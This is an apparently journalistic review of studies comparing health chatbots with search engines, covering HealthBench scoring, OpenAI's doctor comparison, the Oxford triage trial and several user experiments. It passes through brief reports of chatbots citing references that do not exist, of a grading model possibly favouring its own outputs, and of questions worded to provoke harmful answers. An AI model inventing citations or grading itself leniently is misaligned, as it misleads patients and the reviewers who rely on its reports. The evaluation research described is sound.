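Ren and Sun published *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* in January 2026, but ran their tests in December 2024. They put 45 questions in Chinese to five language models and took the top result from Google, Bing and Baidu. Four orthodontists, who didn't know which answer came from where, gave the models a median of 4.00 out of 5 for quality and the search engines 3.50. The models also scored higher on readability (4.00 against 3.75), empathy (3.75 against 3.50) and overall satisfaction. No patients took part, so the empathy and satisfaction scores are the orthodontists' guesses at how a patient would feel.

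The averages combine models that scored very differently. For medical accuracy, GPT-4o scored 4.50, but the Chinese models Kimi and ERNIE Bot scored 3.50, the same as Google and slightly below Bing and Baidu. Ren and Sun also told each model to act as an orthodontic specialist and to answer in about 125 words, while the search engine's top page was written for anyone who found it. An expert introduction could change scores considerably on the TREC questions, so the prompt may account for some of the models' lead here.

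AI summaries complicate the more recent comparisons. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, asked German patient organisations for the 80 questions that mattered most to people with lupus and three related illnesses. Between August and October 2025 they put these to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and "Google Search". For Google they recorded the AI Overview, so the study compares three chatbots with a fourth language model, not with web pages.

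Five rheumatologists rated the answers from all four as medically correct on the whole, with averages between 1.23 and 1.98 on a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 inadequate. They most often ranked Gemini first (63% of the time) and Google's overview last (57%), and patients ranked them similarly. Google ranked low partly because no overview appeared for eight questions, and Kremer and colleagues automatically ranked a missing answer last. Individual raters agreed only weakly with one another, which suggests that the differences between the answers were often a matter of personal preference.

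There is very little direct evidence on the models of 2026. No group appears to have repeated the 150-question comparison on them, although Fernández-Pichel and colleagues published their code and outputs. *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google* came out in September 2026 but tested a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Chatbots have probably improved since then. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions twice. It gave 53 fully accurate answers in December 2024 and 57 in August 2026. That difference could be chance, and they did not test a search engine, so their result can't show whether the gap between chatbots and search engines has widened.

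### Answers to ready-made questions

All of these comparisons used prewritten questions, but the man with the tight chest has to write his own. If he suspects his dinner, he might ask whether an antacid can relieve chest discomfort. The correct answer is yes, if the cause is acid reflux. Both tools could answer correctly, and he could still take an antacid and go to bed while having a heart attack. A test made of yes-or-no questions cannot detect this kind of failure, because it comes from his choice of question.

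The simulated searchers also accepted every page that gave an answer, while real people skip pages, misread them and prefer the ones that agree with them. In Levine and Mehrotra's survey, searching improved people's diagnoses only slightly. Their task was harder than answering yes or no, but the small gain suggests that a lot of accurate information on the web doesn't influence readers' decisions. Only trials with people can show whether they make better use of accurate information from a chatbot.

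The design may also be unfair to chatbots. The researchers recorded only one reply to each question, so a chatbot that sensibly asked the man where the tightness was or when it had started would have received no answer and earned no marks on the yes-or-no test.

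## How doctors grade chatbots' health answers

When doctors grade a chatbot's full reply, they can give it credit for asking a sensible question about the man's arm, which they could not do in a yes-or-no test. But graders have reached very different conclusions. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that doctors had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it gives to free users, above answers written by other doctors. Two months earlier, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues had reported in *BMJ Open* that half of the answers they collected from five chatbots were problematic. Both findings could well be right, because the two teams asked different models different questions and used different standards for a bad answer.

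### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations between a chatbot and either a member of the public or a health professional. For each conversation, doctors wrote a rubric, a list of marking criteria that are each worth a number of points. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, across seven themes that include emergency referrals and asking for missing context, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. A reply can earn up to 10 points for a good feature and lose up to 10 for misinformation or a harmful suggestion, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains.

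The model under test writes a reply. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score for one conversation is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where *w* is the number of points a criterion is worth, and *z* is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The top line adds up all the points, including negative ones. The bottom line adds up only the positive points on offer, so a perfect reply scores 1, or 100%.

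Suppose the man writes that his chest has felt tight for half an hour and asks what it could be. The chatbot lists some likely causes, asks about his arm, and suggests he take an antacid and see whether the feeling passes. With an invented rubric, the marking might look like this:

| Criterion | Worth | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Asks whether the tightness spreads to his arm or jaw | +5 | Yes | 5 |
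| Explains that a heart attack can feel like tightness | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Mentions other causes, such as acid reflux | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests an antacid and waiting | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 7 of 25 possible points, or 28%. Without the antacid it would have scored 60%. A reply that said only "Call an ambulance now" would have scored 52%, for the ambulance and the plain language, even though it is the most likely to save his life. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this scoring compensatory, because good points can make up for bad ones. We therefore can't tell from an average HealthBench score how many replies left out the most important thing.

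A single reply can also score below zero. If the chatbot had only told him, in plain language, to take an antacid and wait, it would have scored −20%. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official method counts that −20% in full and changes a negative result to zero only if it is the average over all the conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* describes a different method, which changes every negative score to zero before averaging and so treats a dangerous reply as no worse than a useless one. A model that scored 60% on one conversation and −20% on another would average 20% by the first method and 30% by the second.

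OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marking agreed with doctors' marking about as well as the doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is reassuring, but GPT-4.1 was also one of the two models that OpenAI said had outscored doctors on the test. A model might mark its own work leniently, though specific yes-or-no criteria leave less room for that than an overall mark would.

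*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, criticises the criteria because doctors chose and weighted them by judgement, with no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. So a reply could earn points for advice that many doctors give but trials don't support.

### The professional version and current scores

OpenAI selected the 525 tasks in its newer test, HealthBench Professional, from 15,079 conversations that doctors had with a chatbot. *MDIA* (2026) describes the tasks as covering consultations, paperwork and medical research, with some deliberately tricky cases. The scoring adjusts for length, since a long answer can meet more criteria just by including more information.

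These users are clinicians, who know which details to include and may notice when an answer is wrong. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a chatbot works well for patients, who often can't do either.

When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI published these scores on HealthBench Professional in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
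| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself. The figure for its own model, Astra, may not be final. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier tests, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A score of 63% means that the answers earned an average of 63% of the available points, not that 63% of them were right. OpenAI chose the test cases because they were informative.

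Breaking the scores down by skill is more useful. The InclusionMed Collaboration's *InclusionMed* (2026) ran 22 recent models on HealthBench Professional and four other medical tests. Among the ten best models overall, the median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for tasks about communicating with patients but 48.8 for tasks about safety and ethics. Safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of chatbot matters. When the researchers sorted the individual criteria by type, the models did worst on those about gathering and clarifying information. This weakness is worrying because a patient may type only "tight chest", and the chatbot would need to ask for more detail.

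The collaboration left the original HealthBench out of its index because models' scores on it barely differed. When the researchers ran it on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to much weaker ones such as Qwen3.8 27B, the standard deviation of the scores was no more than 4 points. None of the five tests they kept is mainly about helping patients and the public, so they say that higher scores on the index don't establish that models have got better at helping these people.

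Rubrics can also have flaws. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked at criteria in HealthBench Professional that bundle several requirements. If a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning "at least one" of three warning signs, a reply that mentions one gets all 6. They split such criteria into separate items, so that the same reply would get 2, and regraded six models' answers. Overall scores fell by between 0.6 and 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, but the models stayed in the same order.

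The more basic limitation is that the company that wrote the test also sells chatbots. *MDIA* notes this conflict of interest and treats scores on both versions as technical evidence that cannot replace trials or studies of patient outcomes.

### GPT-5.5 Instant against doctors

In its June 2026 results, OpenAI compared its models directly with doctors. The doctors wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors then reviewed 3,500 responses, some by doctors and some by older and newer models, for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and how much they would help with a health decision. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and the older models on every criterion. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs or a need for referral, and less often failed to ask for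 context it needed.

This result is impressive. The doctors had time to look things up, so the model did not win only because they were rushed or forgetful. Of these tests, this one also comes closest to a comparison with web search, although doctors did the searching rather than patients.

The comparison may overstate the model's advantage. More than 260 doctors work with OpenAI on health, and they have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their feedback shapes how ChatGPT answers, so the model has had far more practice than any individual doctor at writing the kind of reply that medical reviewers like. Some of that practice teaches it things patients need, such as mentioning warning signs, but some may only make its replies sound better. A chatbot's style is also easy to recognise, so reviewers could have identified its replies even if they were not told who wrote them.

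The comparison also left out much of what doctors do in a clinic, where they could look at the man, take his blood pressure and run a heart tracing. OpenAI's reviewers judged its model's written replies to be better than doctors', but that is not evidence that the man would be safer with the model than in a consultation.

### What a 71% fall can tell us

OpenAI also uses automated monitors to check ChatGPT's real health conversations for factual errors. It reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months, but it did not say what the share was.

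Without the starting point, the remaining number of errors could be almost anything. If the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day got just one answer each, the same 71% fall could mean any of the following:

| Flagged before | Flagged after | Flagged answers a day, before | Flagged answers a day, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 4,000,000 | 1,160,000 |
| 1% | 0.29% | 400,000 | 116,000 |
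| 0.1% | 0.029% | 40,000 | 11,600 |

The figure is still some evidence of the direction of change. If the monitors caught one error in five both before and after, and never raised a false alarm, real errors also fell by 71%. If the newer model makes subtler mistakes that the monitors miss more often, real errors fell by less. False alarms could mean that real errors fell by more, since a steady number of them would hide part of the improvement. A change in what people asked could also have moved the rate in either direction.

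So ChatGPT has probably become more accurate. To find out whether it makes fewer errors than the pages a search engine returns, we would need error rates for both, measured in the same way.

### Questions designed to cause trouble

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all of which attract a lot of misinformation. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards false claims or harmful advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives two examples: whether 5G causes cancer, and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second assumes that raw milk has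 health benefits, so a good answer has to reject that assumption.

Two experts in each field rated the answers. They counted an answer as problematic if an ordinary person who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or be harmed. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of answers were problematic, 30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly" so.

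Those percentages come to 124 and 49 of the 250 answers. Forty of the 49 highly problematic answers were replies to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. Closed questions, which had one correct answer, led to far fewer problematic answers. Many patients ask open-ended questions, which is a reason to be cautious about the yes-or-no comparison by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues.

The chatbots also sounded confident, giving few caveats and refusing to answer only twice. Their answers were about as difficult as university reading. The experts marked answers down for false balance too, which meant presenting scientific and unscientific claims as though they deserved similar weight.

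The researchers acknowledge that their wording may have overstated how common problems are. Few people ask about raw milk in a way designed to trip up a chatbot, but some sincerely believe it is good for them and may phrase the question in just that way. The audit gives a reasonable idea of how chatbots in February 2025 answered people who started from a false belief, but it is a poor guide to how they answered everyone else.

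### Questions that people made up themselves

*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long competition that researchers at Pennsylvania State University ran in autumn 2024. In it, 34 students and staff chose their own questions and submitted 212 chatbot answers. They could ask about real or imagined health concerns, as a patient or as a medical professional. Nine doctors divided up the answers and rated each one from 0 to 5 for validity, harm and two other qualities.

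The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it scored at least 3 for validity, and 76.2% did. They counted it as not harmful if it scored 2 or less for harm, and 67.3% did. So about 24% of the answers were inaccurate, while about 33% scored 3 or more for harm. Even if every inaccurate answer was also harmful, around 9% of all the answers must have been accurate by this standard but still fairly harmful. The man's list of six causes, with heart attack fourth, would be an example.

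The headline figure mostly reflects one old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote 140 of the answers. Of those, 73.6% were accurate. GPT-4o did better, with 84.6% accurate and 80.8% not harmful, but people submitted only 26 of its answers. Only one doctor rated each answer, so with such a small sample, a strict or lenient doctor could have changed GPT-4o's results considerably.

The prizes may also have affected the results. Most of the prize money went to the entries with the best ratings, but $1,000 went to the participant whose entries were rated most harmful. Some participants were presumably trying to get dangerous answers, and others very good ones.

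Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* says that the chatbots' error rate was roughly double that of human doctors. No doctor answered the competition's questions, so that comparison must rely on other research that used different questions. OpenAI's study has limitations, but it had doctors and models reply to the same conversations.

### Whether chatbots find the underlying research

An answer can satisfy a doctor and still rest on a poor selection of studies. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in July 2026 on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, using questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews. For each review, experts search for all the studies on a treatment, exclude those that don't meet their criteria and draw a conclusion from the rest.

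On average, a chatbot's answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the experts had included. ChatGPT cited 63.1%, Claude 37.0% and Gemini 17.3%. The researchers also tested versions of each question that differed only in the opening sentence, which presented the user as a patient, a clinician or a researcher. Answers to supposed patients cited 36.1% of the studies, and answers to supposed researchers cited 42.8%.

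A chatbot could cite different studies when asked the same question again. The researchers asked each chatbot each question four times in each role and compared the included studies it cited. On average, 56% of the studies cited in either of two Gemini answers were cited in both. For ChatGPT, the figure was 80%.

It is unclear how much this matters to patients. The chatbots were more likely to find large studies, which usually give more precise results, so an answer based on a third of the evidence may reach the same conclusion as the full review. The researchers also told the chatbots not to use reviews. In ordinary use, a patient would be better off if the chatbot found the Cochrane review and summarised it. Still, the trials listed under a chatbot's answer may be only a minority of those that exist.

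In an earlier study of the content of chatbots' answers, *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026) had medical librarians write evidence summaries for 45 clinical questions. The librarians usually spend about eight hours on each question. Between January and April 2025, the researchers asked five chatbots the same questions. Only 20.9% of the 225 answers fully matched the librarians' summaries, 78.7% partly matched, and one did not match at all.

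The low figure for full matches understates how much the chatbots and librarians agreed. The researchers counted an answer as only a partial match if either the chatbot or the librarian mentioned something extra, even when the two agreed on every point they both covered. The librarians added extra points more often than the chatbots did. No clinician had checked the librarians' summaries, and the researchers sensibly did not treat them as the correct answers.

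Chatbots' references have been a clearer weakness. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's did not exist. Claude avoided much of the problem by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions about rosacea, a skin condition that reddens the face.

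### Why the verdicts are so far apart

Much of the disagreement comes from which ratings researchers count as acceptable. In the Penn State study, 22% of answers scored 5 for validity and 34% scored 4. If the researchers had required a score of at least 4, they would have reported 56% accuracy instead of 76% from the same ratings. Tiller and colleagues could have emphasized the 19.6% of answers that were highly problematic instead of the 49.6% that were problematic at all. With both changes, the results of the Penn State competition would have looked worse than those of Tiller's audit.

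Other studies also found fewer dangerous answers than flawed ones. Draelos and colleagues, cited in the rosacea study, graded four chatbots' answers to questions in which patients sought medical advice. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports that 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none of the 44 met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice.

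The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. Draelos and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o, from roughly the same generation as those in the *BMJ Open* audit, and all four had a lower rate of problematic answers than the audit's 49.6%. Their patients wanted advice and were not trying to trip up the chatbot. However, the two teams may have defined "problematic" differently, so we can't say how large the effect is.

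Newer models should also do better, and OpenAI's results suggest that they do. GPT-5.5 Instant was released 15 months after the audit. All eight flawed answers about the wrist injury came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. But each product gave only 11 answers, and a chatbot that got a quarter of such questions wrong would have about a 4% chance of answering all 11 correctly. Putting Tiller's 50 questions to current chatbots and having experts grade the answers in the same way would show how much has changed.

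Different graders also notice different mistakes. HealthBench's grader works from a list that doctors wrote in advance, so a false claim that none of them expected may not lower the model's score. The experts in the audit could object to anything they read. The doctors on OpenAI's panel compared replies, and a reply can be better than a doctor's but still contain a mistake. GPT-5.5 Instant could quite possibly write better replies than most doctors and still give a bad answer about raw milk.

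None of these tests compared chatbots with search engines. Even if half of the chatbots' answers about stem cells and raw milk were problematic, the first page of search results for the same questions might have been better, or worse if it was full of clinics selling stem cells. The doctors in OpenAI's study could use the internet, but they wrote the replies themselves, and the panel didn't grade the pages they found.

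Adding a search engine to HealthBench would be hard because its rubrics suit conversations. A web page can't ask the man whether the tightness has spread to his arm, so it would lose those 5 points even if it prominently displayed advice to call an ambulance. A fairer comparison might score both tools only on whether the reader would see the most important advice and whether they would see anything dangerous.

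## What people decide after using a chatbot or a search engine

Chatbots do better than search engines when researchers grade their answers, but most of that lead disappears when people use them to decide what to do. In a large trial led by the University of Oxford, people who used a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people who used their normal methods, mainly search engines, but were worse at working out what was wrong. Smaller experiments have also found little overall difference, though they give some idea of where each tool helps.

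### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and a panel of doctors had agreed on the right course of action.

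The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, including the National Health Service website and their own experience. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that most of them typed the symptoms into Google or another search engine. Participants then said what they thought was wrong and what they would do about it, such as treating it at home, seeing a GP or calling an ambulance.

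The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no participant in between. These are the results as given by Reuters and by heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, from a German technology news site:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% | about 43% |

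Chatbot users did no better than the control group, as several news reports said, and they did clearly worse at naming a relevant condition. DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so comparing 47% with about 33.5% gives 1.76.) The control group was also better at naming the most serious "red flag" conditions.

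Choosing the right action matters more for safety than identifying the condition, because someone who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets one. The two groups chose the right action about equally often, so the trial is not evidence that chatbots are more dangerous than search engines. Both groups chose wrongly more than half the time. Similarly, in Levine and Mehrotra's survey, searching slightly improved people's diagnoses but did not improve their triage.

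DHInsights also reports that chatbot users tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. This is more worrying than overestimating it, but the control group may have made the same mistake just as often.

The models' own accuracy also limited how much they could help. A participant who copied out the whole scenario and did exactly what the model advised would have been right only 56% of the time, about 13 percentage points better than the control group. Danielle Bitterman of the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients use AI, thinks this is because models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports and get much less practice at the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, The Star, first published in the New York Times).

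### What the chat logs showed

The researchers read the conversations to find out at what point the right answer was lost. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The figure was still 65 to 73%, according to heise, when participants described the problem in their own words. But participants gave a relevant condition in their final answer at most 34.5% of the time.

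So more relevant conditions were lost after the chatbot replied than before. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition had learned it from the chatbot, roughly half of the people who were shown one didn't name it. This is partly because a model gets credit if any of the conditions it mentions is right, while the reader has to pick from the list.

Some participants left out details the model needed. One wrote about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The scenario described gallstones, but the participant had not said where the pain was or how often it came.

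In the best-known example, two people with the scenario about bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called it the worst headache ever and said it had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room.

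The word "suddenly" is a real medical clue, so the difference in advice was not entirely arbitrary. But as the statistician Thomas Lumley points out in *Medical chatbots* (2026), the stiff neck was also a warning sign, and both people had mentioned it. The second reply was bad even given only the information in the message. It is also hard to know how much the wording affected the advice, because the same message might have got a better reply on another try.

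The Star reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from users, though this is probably a rough estimate because Reuters says the team studied only around 30 of the conversations in detail. Calling these mistakes "user error" also seems harsh, since patients don't know which details matter. Lumley argues that learning what to ask a non-specialist is an important part of a doctor's training. Bean said that chatbots should ask follow-up questions and that the burden should not necessarily fall on users.

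### How much did the models know "alone"?

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that it was somewhat misleading to say the models did better alone. The people who wrote the models' queries probably knew the subject and had experience with language models, so 94.9% is the score of a model with expert help.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) goes further and argues that in a ready-written case, somebody has already decided which symptoms matter and described them clearly. Patients arrive without this work done, and a high score on ready-written cases is no evidence that a model can help them do it. The paper calls this the "preformulation gap". On this view, a better test would check whether the model asks key questions before giving advice and corrects a patient who has an unsafe plan.

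The Oxford team also compared the scores of participants who had the models' help with the models' own scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The models scored higher in 26 of 30 comparisons. In some, the model scored above 80% while participants scored below 20%.

Schmid's objection affects how we explain the drop from 94.9% to 34.5%, but not the comparison between people who had a chatbot and people who didn't, which is the relevant one for deciding whether patients should switch.

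Prolific, which helped fund the trial, makes its money by finding people to take part in studies, so it has a mild interest in the trial's conclusion that chatbots need testing with real users. A German foundation and the British and US governments also funded the work.

### When somebody else writes the question

The Oxford participants had to describe the problem and then make sense of the reply. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the first step, so its experiment shows what people do with advice based on a full description.

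In March 2024, researchers gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 vignettes. The vignettes came from real patients, who had written down their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and chose again. The researchers entered the symptoms themselves, and participants saw only the results.

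| Agreed level of care | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada made people's decisions more accurate overall, but ChatGPT did not. After reading ChatGPT's advice, more people recognised an emergency and fewer recognised a problem they could treat at home. Based on the percentages, 20 of 22 people chose emergency care when it was needed, up from 15, and 10 of 123 chose self-care when it was appropriate, down from 20.

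With only 22 people, the improvement on emergencies could easily be chance. If it is real, ChatGPT's advice reduced the most dangerous mistakes but increased unnecessary visits to the doctor. Ada's lead comes mainly from the least serious cases. Of the 34 extra people who made the right decision after seeing its advice, 29 had self-care cases. Getting these cases right is useful because it saves people a trip and frees up appointments, but it is a different benefit from catching heart attacks.

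Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people while they used one of the tools. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent, but was then confused because ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Others who got contradictory or overwhelming information decided to see a doctor quickly. That is sensible for one person, but it could lead to many more doctor's visits if a lot of people did the same.

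This push towards more urgent care is the opposite of what happened in the Oxford trial, where participants underestimated how urgent their cases were. One possible reason is that the German researchers gave ChatGPT the whole description, while Oxford participants often left out the alarming parts. The mix of cases probably matters too, because about four in ten of the German participants had a self-care case, where the only possible mistake is to be too cautious.

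The experiment had no search group. ChatGPT did not change participants' overall score, which is no worse than the result Levine and Mehrotra's participants got from searching the web in 2019, although the cases and scoring were different. The result does not support recommending symptom checkers in general, because Kopka and colleagues chose Ada for being one of the best in earlier tests.

### Finding the right service

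After deciding to get help, a patient has to find it. Simmich and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, tested this step with 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, between November 2024 and January 2025. They randomly assigned 47 people to Microsoft Copilot and 50 to Google. Everyone read five short stories about people in rural or regional areas and completed eight tasks, such as finding a physiotherapist who works by video or phone, or working out who qualifies for a travel subsidy.

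Copilot users scored 68.2% on average and Google users 65.9%. Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. In one, 84% of them correctly named the service that handles aged care applications, compared with 58% of Google users. In the other, they listed more of the conditions for getting a mobility allowance, an average of 4.67 out of 6 compared with 3.43 for Google users.

For the other six tasks, the differences could be chance. But Google users did better on all three that required exact contact details for one particular service or agency:

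| Task | Copilot users fully correct | Google users fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number for help with the mobility allowance | 64% | 79% |
| Name and address of a nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% |
| Contact details for the travel subsidy agency | 40% | 50% |

A study of 97 people is too small to establish that chatbots are better at explaining complicated rules and search engines are better at finding phone numbers. The difference is plausible, but Copilot users were no worse at finding physiotherapists or care homes.

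The scoring probably made Copilot look better than it was. Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information but took none away for wrong information, so an answer with two wrong phone numbers and the right one would have got full marks. Longer answers also had more chances to score, and Copilot users' answers were typically more than twice as long, perhaps because they could paste in Copilot's text.

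Unlike in the Oxford study, people in this study scored higher than the chatbot did alone. When the researchers pasted the same tasks into Copilot two months earlier, it averaged 58.2%, 10 points less than the people who later used it. The researchers tried each task only three times, and Copilot may have improved before participants used it. But participants could also ask again if an answer looked wrong or open the web pages Copilot had used, and it is much easier to check whether a clinic exists than whether a headache is a migraine.

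Copilot users got more accurate answers than Google users on two tasks, but they rated themselves less willing to adopt their tool and said it took more effort to learn.

### Using a chatbot and a search engine together

Patients can use both tools, and might reasonably hope that each would catch the other's mistakes. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) observed 22 people using web results and a chat with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, side by side on one screen. Each participant answered four yes-or-no questions about treatments before and after using the tools, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews.

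| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction (stretching the spine) help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

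After using the tools, people were right 61.4% of the time. In an earlier study with the same questions, people using an ordinary search engine were right 65% of the time. The difference is about three of the 88 answers, and the two studies had different participants, so it is not evidence that adding a chatbot made people less accurate.

Participants got 56 answers right before they started and 54 afterwards, but they were much more confident at the end. On the traction question, only three of the 22 were right at the end, although the group's average confidence had more than doubled.

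People who used only the search engine got 77% right, those who used only the chatbot got 76%, and those who used both got 47%. Mayerhofer and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficult questions, on which people did use both tools more often, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The published percentages imply that on the two difficult questions, people who only searched were right 5 or 6 times out of 11, and people who used both were right 5 or 6 times out of 29. Participants chose their own tools, so perhaps the ones who found a good page stopped there and the ones who were confused carried on, but most answers from people who used both were still wrong on these questions, even with the chatbot's help.

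Participants who checked what they found, by comparing sources, looking at dates or looking for agreement between pages, were no more likely to be right than those who didn't. They hardly checked at all when they used only the chatbot. This version gave no sources, and only one person asked for any.

The correct answer to both questions that people got worse at was "no". Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, found a likely reason. They gave each of 261 people one of three questions from the same set to research, and labelled the short extracts in their search results. Extracts that gave only a yes answer were about twice as common as those that gave only a no. When people first clicked on an extract with a clear answer, that answer was yes 97% of the time. In the end, 89% of those asked about melatonin correctly said it works, but only 33% of those asked about traction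 correctly said it doesn't. People who look up a treatment are apparently quite likely to end up believing it works, whichever tool they use.

Bink and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an AI summary is wrong. They randomly assigned people to see ordinary links, links with an AI summary above them, or links with the summary and a chatbot that coached users in judging sources. The researchers made the summary give the wrong answer whenever someone tried to get a direct answer to the question. With ordinary links, 65.9% of people finished with the right answer, compared with 43.2% with the wrong summary. Average confidence was almost the same, so people who had been misled mostly didn't know it.

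The coaching chatbot asked questions instead of giving answers, which annoyed some participants. In that group, 52.2% were right, which is not clearly different from either of the other groups. They spent an average of three minutes talking to the chatbot, and fewer than half then opened a search result, whereas 85% of the people given ordinary links opened one. Across all three groups, 62% of people who opened a result were right, compared with 40% of those who didn't, though the people who opened one may have been more careful to begin with.

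Real AI summaries are not always wrong, so the 23-point fall is the effect of a wrong summary, not the average effect. If a correct summary helped as much as a wrong one hurt, summaries would do more good than harm as long as more than half were right. The experiment had no group with correct summaries, so we don't know how much they help.

People may follow chatbots' advice less often in daily life than in these experiments. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, about half of the 63 people who had used a chatbot for health information said they had followed its advice, and about a fifth said they had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines. Following the advice less often limits both the harm from wrong answers and the benefit from right ones, but checking it less often makes people less likely to catch errors.

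### Actors, old models and mixed control groups

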